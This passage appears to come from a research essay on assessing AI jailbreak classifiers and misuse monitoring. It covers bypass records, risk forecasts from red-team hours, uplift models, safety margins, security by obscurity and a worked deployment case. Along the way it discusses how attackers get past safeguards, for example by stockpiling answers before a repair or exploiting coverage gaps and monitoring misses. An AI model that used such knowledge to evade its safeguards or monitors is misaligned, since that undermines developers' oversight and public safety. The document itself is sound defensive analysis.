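| Users and coverage | 40 million monthly users; runs on all public chats but not on the platform where contractors rate answers | Synthesis |
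| Harmless requests blocked | 0.4% by version 1.3; 0.1% by version 2.0 | Synthesis |
| Attack effort | 300 skilled hours up to the third bypass, then 2,300 on version 1.3 and 400 on version 2.0; no automated attacks; public effort unknown | AI guidance; split by version is synthesis |
| Bypasses found | 14 January, 6 February and 3 March 2025, all by testers | Aviation |
| What each bypass unlocked | Detailed answers to two, one and four of ten test questions | Synthesis |
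| Date each became public | None known to be public by 1 December 2026 | AI guidance |
| Repair time | Three, five and eight days from report to full release; variations then failed | Synthesis |
| Detection rate | Monitoring caught 18 of 20 harmful conversations that testers held with the filter switched off, October 2025 | AI guidance for the test; synthesis for the figure |
| Changes since the last test | Model B gained persistent memory in October 2026 | Aviation |

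Recording hours by version makes a large difference to the forecast. The formula T/(T + x) gives the filter an 84% chance of surviving 500 more hours if T includes all 2,700 hours since the third bypass, but only 44% if T is limited to the 400 hours on version 2.0. Version 2.0 also blocks fewer harmless requests, so some attacks that failed against version 1.3 might now succeed. An assessor who saw only "3,000 hours, three bypasses, all repaired" could not know that the filter had changed in this way or how few hours the current version had run.

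The last row shows that nobody has attacked the filter since Model B gained its memory, so none of the 3,000 hours covers an attack that uses that memory.

The coverage field comes from Anthropic's experience with its contractor platforms, where some of its classifiers were not running. Filling in the field correctly would have required checking where the classifiers were running, because an entry copied from the design documents would have been wrong. The record should therefore also give the date of the last check.

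The detection rate should be reported with its sample size, because with 18 successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The test was also run before the move to Model B, and harmful conversations in which the model runs code may give the monitoring system quite different input from the test conversations.

The record should split "date found" into the first known use of a bypass and the date it was reported, because an outsider may use a bypass for months before the developer hears of it. The time from report to repair shows how quickly the developer works, while the time from first use to repair shows how long people were exposed. If the developer has deleted the older logs, it should enter the first use as unknown, because using the report date instead could understate the exposure.

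A developer also needs to set its definitions before it sees the results. Under DO-178C, a company states in advance what it will count as an error, what error rate is acceptable and which problems would invalidate the history. AI developers could do the same for bypasses. The number of universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's public challenge depended on the definition, and a developer that defines the term afterwards will be tempted to choose the definition that gives the lowest count.

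### Who should see the record

To redo the calculations, reviewers need to know the hours and bypasses for each version, the definitions used, what access the testers had, and the results of the detection test. They also need to know about bypasses the developer hasn't repaired, since a record that leaves those out could make a weak safeguard look strong.

Some of the same entries would help an attacker. The old filter's record lists a platform where the filter doesn't run and an untested new feature. A description of the two conversations that monitoring missed would show criminals how to avoid notice. Repair times would help too, because they suggest how long a new bypass will keep working.

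Publishing a safeguard's unrepaired bypasses would mostly save attackers the work of finding them, because the developer already knows about them. Anderson's argument that publication helps attackers and defenders equally is about a system's design, which both sides still have to search for flaws. Publishing a bypass is easier to justify after the developer repairs it, because other developers can then test their own filters for the same weakness. Attackers can still learn from the description, so it makes sense to wait until testers have tried variations of the bypass on the repaired version.

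Official guidance allows developers to show different readers different amounts of detail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends regular public reports with as much detail about safeguards as developers can share without making the safeguards ineffective, and accepts that some material should go only to national security authorities. AISI wants outside experts to review the developer's full justification and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive parts removed. Under the EU code, companies report to the European AI Office, which must respect confidentiality.

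For the old filter, the developer could publish the versions, hours, bypass counts and definitions. It could give the unrepaired bypasses, coverage gaps and missed conversations to a regulator or an independent tester. The developer should note in the public summary that this second group has been left out. Otherwise readers may take an empty field to mean there was nothing to report.

Publication also gives developers a reason not to search hard for bypasses or list them all, because a developer that does both can seem less safe than one that barely looks. To reduce a similar fear, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's law, however, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a company has a reason to promise as little as possible about the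 records it will keep.

Someone independent therefore has to compare the public summary with the full record. In aviation, the company must agree on its definitions and methods with the certification authority before it can claim credit for service history. AI developers have few equivalent checks, even internal ones. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

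## How to weigh the history in a deployment decision

A developer with a complete record still has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough for its next model, and knowing how many hours it takes to defeat isn't enough to decide that. A safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat may deter someone who wants to embarrass the company, yet barely slow down someone planning a mass poisoning. Clymer and colleagues try to account for this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, by converting attack effort into an estimate of harm.

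### From red-team hours to risk

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of one route to harm. Red-team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the organisers instead tell members when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. They base the size of the penalty on the results of a second red team, which tries to get around the identity checks. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), that gives the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

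An "uplift model" converts the curve into risk. It covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that such an attempt succeeds after t days with an unprotected model, and p_post(t) the chance with a protected one. If a novice can use Q answers a day, the key equation is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

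In words, a novice with the protected model gets as far as one with the unprotected model, but E(r) days later. The yearly risk is then:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the harm that the deployment adds by taking R for the protected model and subtracting the R that would exist with no AI assistant.

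Suppose 20 novices a year start an attempt, and each needs 180 answers at three a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 60 days, and those who finish have a 10% chance of success. If half of them are willing to spend 60 days, about one a year succeeds. If safeguards add 90 days, and only one novice in ten will spend 150, about one succeeds every five years. A published universal jailbreak that cuts the added time to two days brings the rate back to almost one a year.

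A deployment history matters because it helps the developer estimate today's cost curve and how soon the curve will fall. The number of months the safeguard has lasted is not itself a term in these equations.

The curve can fall after release as more people look for ways around the safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working throughout the deployment and searches forums and black markets for jailbreaks, as a criminal would. If the latest results indicate that risk will exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

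### A universal jailbreak overnight

Clymer and colleagues used their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Novices begin their attempts on random dates and progress slowly until the jailbreak appears. They then keep their progress and continue at the speed an unprotected model allows. Risk rises and eventually levels off at a higher level. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough, even if the only remedy is to restrict access.

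The developer has to notice the jailbreak and fix it within the three months. If a private group uses a jailbreak for ten weeks before the developer hears of it, only about three weeks remain for the fix. The time available also depends on how far below the limit the risk was at launch, so a developer that launches close to its limit will have less.

The uplift model rests on the first six assumptions below, and the simulation adds the last three.

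| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of effort | A few answers are enough to cause harm within days |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A political crisis or a famous new model sets off a burst of attempts |
| Attempts are independent | Novices share working methods or help each other |
| The assistant affects risk only by saving time | It also suggests the idea, or makes a daunting project look manageable |
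| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model | They ask only what gets through and find the rest elsewhere |
| Novices gain nothing from extra requests on one day | They store answers for later |
| After the jailbreak, the assistant is as useful as an unprotected one | The jailbreak makes its answers worse, so the simulation overstates the risk |
| Speed of progress depends only on the assistant and the progress so far | Two novices at the same stage have different skills or equipment |
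| The jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts | News of it attracts people who would not otherwise have tried |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the first six are false but argue that developers can choose cautious values for all of them. However, an overly cautious model that keeps predicting disaster burdens companies for no reason.

Stored answers are a particular problem for the one-month response. Someone who expects a repair has every reason to ask all 180 questions in an afternoon and save the answers, which a repair four weeks later can't remove. Saving answers helps less with projects that go wrong in unexpected ways, because the novice can't know in advance which questions a failed experiment will raise.

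The argument is weakest for harms that need only a few requests. If three answers are enough, a classifier that the developer retrains every 24 hours may improve too late, and a rule that suspends users after repeated suspicious requests may never apply. The three-month delay no longer applies either. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. For these harms, the developer has to prevent even the first bypass, so the chance that no bypass occurs matters far more than the speed of repair.

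### How large the margin of safety should be

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a margin of safety, which is a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk that may emerge in use. The margin can allow for what attackers will learn after release and for attackers who have more time and resources than the red team had. The institute recommends a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain but gives no figures.

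One way to set the margin is to estimate how much attackers will learn before the next full test. Suppose the time needed to defeat a safeguard halves every six months, and the developer wants it to stay above 20 hours. The safeguard then has to start at about 28 hours if the developer tests every three months, or 80 hours if it tests once a year. Frequent testing can therefore replace much of the margin, and it is probably easier than making a safeguard three times as hard to defeat.

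Hardly anyone knows the halving time for a real safeguard. A developer could measure it by having new testers attack a frozen copy of an old system. The published figures are less useful because Anthropic changed the threshold and the model between tests of its original classifier design.

A published universal jailbreak can reduce the effort needed to bypass a safeguard from 80 hours to minutes. In the example with 20 novices, risk would then climb towards one success a year, however strong the safeguard had been. A larger margin only delays when risk passes the limit, so it has to be large enough to give the developer time to finish a repair. A developer that can't show that its margin is large enough has other options in the institute's guideline, including delaying or limiting the release.

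### Counting on attackers' unfamiliarity

Attackers often need time to learn a new system, as the honeymoon study suggests. People disagree about whether a developer may include this temporary advantage in its safety case.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals it, as long as the key, which its users can easily change, remains secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. On this view, a developer should give a safeguard no credit for being unfamiliar to attackers.

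Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the principle to AI. They concede that hiding a design can slow attackers, who must first work out what they are facing, but argue that relying on secrecy is risky and can create a false sense of security. They add that, over decades, secrecy has tended to weaken systems indirectly. They don't ask developers to publish every detail.

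Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to a classifier because a classifier has no key. The closest equivalent is its exact parameters, which the developer can change by retraining. But an old cipher key reveals nothing about the next one, whereas in McFadden and colleagues' experiment, practice against one malware detector helped the attacking program defeat another.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) objects that the principle lets attackers query the system but doesn't let the system query them, which makes security look like a game biased in the attackers' favour. An AI developer that runs its own servers is in a better position, because it sees every request, can suspend accounts and can change the safeguard without telling anyone. These advantages are good reasons to invest in monitoring, but they don't show that an untested filter is strong.

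*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) proposes a way to tell when secrecy helps. It compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but works much less well if trespassers can come back, learn from each visit and tell others where the pit is. Attackers can repeatedly test firewalls, popular software and ciphers in this way with little effort.

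An AI classifier faces them too, so any benefit from unfamiliarity is likely to be short-lived on a popular product, though it can still be real. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack.

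In the hardest setting of the malware experiment, most finished attacks failed against an unfamiliar detector. Dark Reading's opinion piece *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* (2021) therefore seems to go too far in calling obscurity meaningless for defending AI systems.

Swire (2004) concluded in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that secrecy is often more useful than supporters of open-source software admit. Surveillance is one of the better cases for secrecy, because a hidden camera, unlike a pit trap, works without revealing itself. This would justify an AI developer keeping secret how it searches stored conversations for misuse, although every ban gives users a hint about its methods.

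Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison with physical security. He argued that you would know if someone stole your chair today, but not necessarily if someone hacked your computer (Aitel 2004). Attackers' unfamiliarity with a safeguard can likewise end without the developer noticing, so a safety case that depends on it may become wrong even though none of its recorded figures have changed.

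A developer could also hold a safeguard in reserve. Swire suggests that a defender who keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones can make each attack resemble a first attack. Similarly, an AI developer could privately test a second classifier with a different design and training data, then switch it on if a universal jailbreak defeats the first. Switching it on could take hours, while designing a new defence might take weeks or months.

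This plan has several problems. Only private testers have tried to break the reserve classifier, and attackers will start to learn how it works as soon as the developer uses it. Their practice on the first classifier may also help them against the reserve. The developer has to update the reserve for each new model, and users go without any extra protection it could provide while it is held back.

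Running the reserve silently on stored conversations would solve part of the last problem. The reserve would block nothing, so attackers could not learn from its outputs, but it might detect bypasses that the first classifier missed. The developer would have to act on these detections sparingly to keep the reserve hidden.

A developer can measure how much its main safeguard relies on attackers being unfamiliar with it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving a red team at least as much information as an attacker would have. The developer could go further and tell one group everything that attackers might learn before the next review, while a second group starts with nothing. If the informed group needs 60 hours to break the safeguard and the other needs 150, the risk estimate should use 60. The other 90 hours of protection may well last for a time, but the developer can't know how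 long.

### A classifier with nine months behind it

Suppose a developer has used a classifier on Model A for nine months and wants it to protect Model B, which could give much more dangerous help. Red-teamers have spent 1,200 hours attacking the classifier, and outsiders have spent the equivalent of 1,800 skilled hours, or 200 a month. Nobody is known to have found a universal jailbreak. The next full review is three months after Model B's release.

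If outsiders kept up the same pace, they would spend 600 hours before the review. The forecast T/(T + x) then gives an 83% chance of reaching it without a universal jailbreak. Four adjustments reduce this figure:

| Adjustment | Past hours that count | Future hours | Chance of no universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 600 | 83% |
| Count only the current version | 1,200 | 600 | 67% |
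| Allow for missed bypasses | 1,000 | 600 | 63% |
| Expect stronger incentives to attack | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Allow for doubt about the new model | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20% |

Two months ago the developer retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Only 1,200 hours, 800 by red-teamers and 400 by outsiders, were spent on the current version. Excluding all the earlier hours is harsh, since the design didn't change. But *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old system's data.

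Red-teamers report what they find, so their 800 hours count in full. In a test, monitoring caught only half of the bypasses that outsiders might use, so the 400 outside hours count as 200.

The largest adjustment is for incentives. Criminals who could do as well with an unprotected model had little reason to attack Model A's classifier, but no unprotected model matches Model B. The developer guesses that attack effort will rise fivefold. The chance after this step would be 45% if effort only doubled and 14% if it rose tenfold. In the uplift model, a more capable assistant may also lead to more attempts and more damage from each success.

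The final adjustment covers the possibility that the classifier works less well on Model B. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider a new system that an assessor believes is no worse than the old one. If the old system fails on a share p of demands, and the assessor's confidence in that belief is c, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as:

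1 − c(1 − p)

With an old failure rate of 1% and 90% confidence, this comes to about 11%, and nearly all of that comes from the assessor's doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* notes that the approach also covers a system that moves to a new environment. Here the developer is 80% confident that the classifier will do no worse on Model B. Suppose the developer also assumes that the classifier is otherwise certain to fail, and that this doubt is independent of how strong the classifier was on Model A. The chance then falls from 25% to 20%.

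The record also lists one unrepaired bypass, which gets answers to three of ten test questions. The developer left it open because a repair would have blocked many legitimate biology questions, and Model A's answers were no better than a textbook's. Model B's answers may be far better. Discounting the hours can't account for this, because anyone who knows the bypass can use it with almost no effort. The developer has to repair the bypass or show that Model B's answers to those questions are harmless too.

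For a 90% chance of three months without a universal jailbreak, the developer would need 27,000 clean hours of new testing on the classifier and Model B together. Counting the 1,000 hours in the table in full would reduce that by less than 4%, so there is little point in arguing about how much the old record should count.

A limited release is more practical. If only vetted organisations have access in the first month, and this limits outside attack effort to 100 hours, then 900 hours of testing without a successful attack would give a 90% chance of none during the month. For the same chance, a wider release that attracted 300 hours of attacks a month would need 2,700 hours of testing, and a public release that attracted 1,000 would need 9,000. Automated attackers could supply many of these hours, but hours from one program partly repeat each other and should count for less.

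The testers should know everything that outsiders could have learned in nine months. They should begin with every recorded bypass and its variations, then attack whatever Model B can do that Model A could not. The old record is most useful for this testing, because it shows which kinds of weakness keep coming back.

The developer should also prepare for somebody finding a universal jailbreak after public release, and test how it would respond. Monitoring would have to catch about 60 out of 60 test cases of a known kind of bypass to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5% of them. Clymer and colleagues and the U.S. AI Safety Institute both suggest practice drills, which would show whether the developer can finish a repair in time. The developer should not assume it has the three months from the simulation, because a more capable model may help novices finish sooner.

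For harms that take novices months to carry out, the developer could release Model B in stages if it repairs the open bypass and the model performs well in these tests. For harms that need only a few answers, quick repairs don't help much, and a 20% chance of avoiding a universal jailbreak is far too low. The developer should limit answers of that kind to vetted users until the new tests justify wider access.

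The new tests may also show that the nine months mainly helped attackers. If informed testers build a universal jailbreak from the old bypasses within their first 50 hours, patching it and spending another thousand hours on the same design probably isn't worthwhile. A classifier that works differently would then be the better choice, even with a much shorter record, if the same testers find it harder to defeat.
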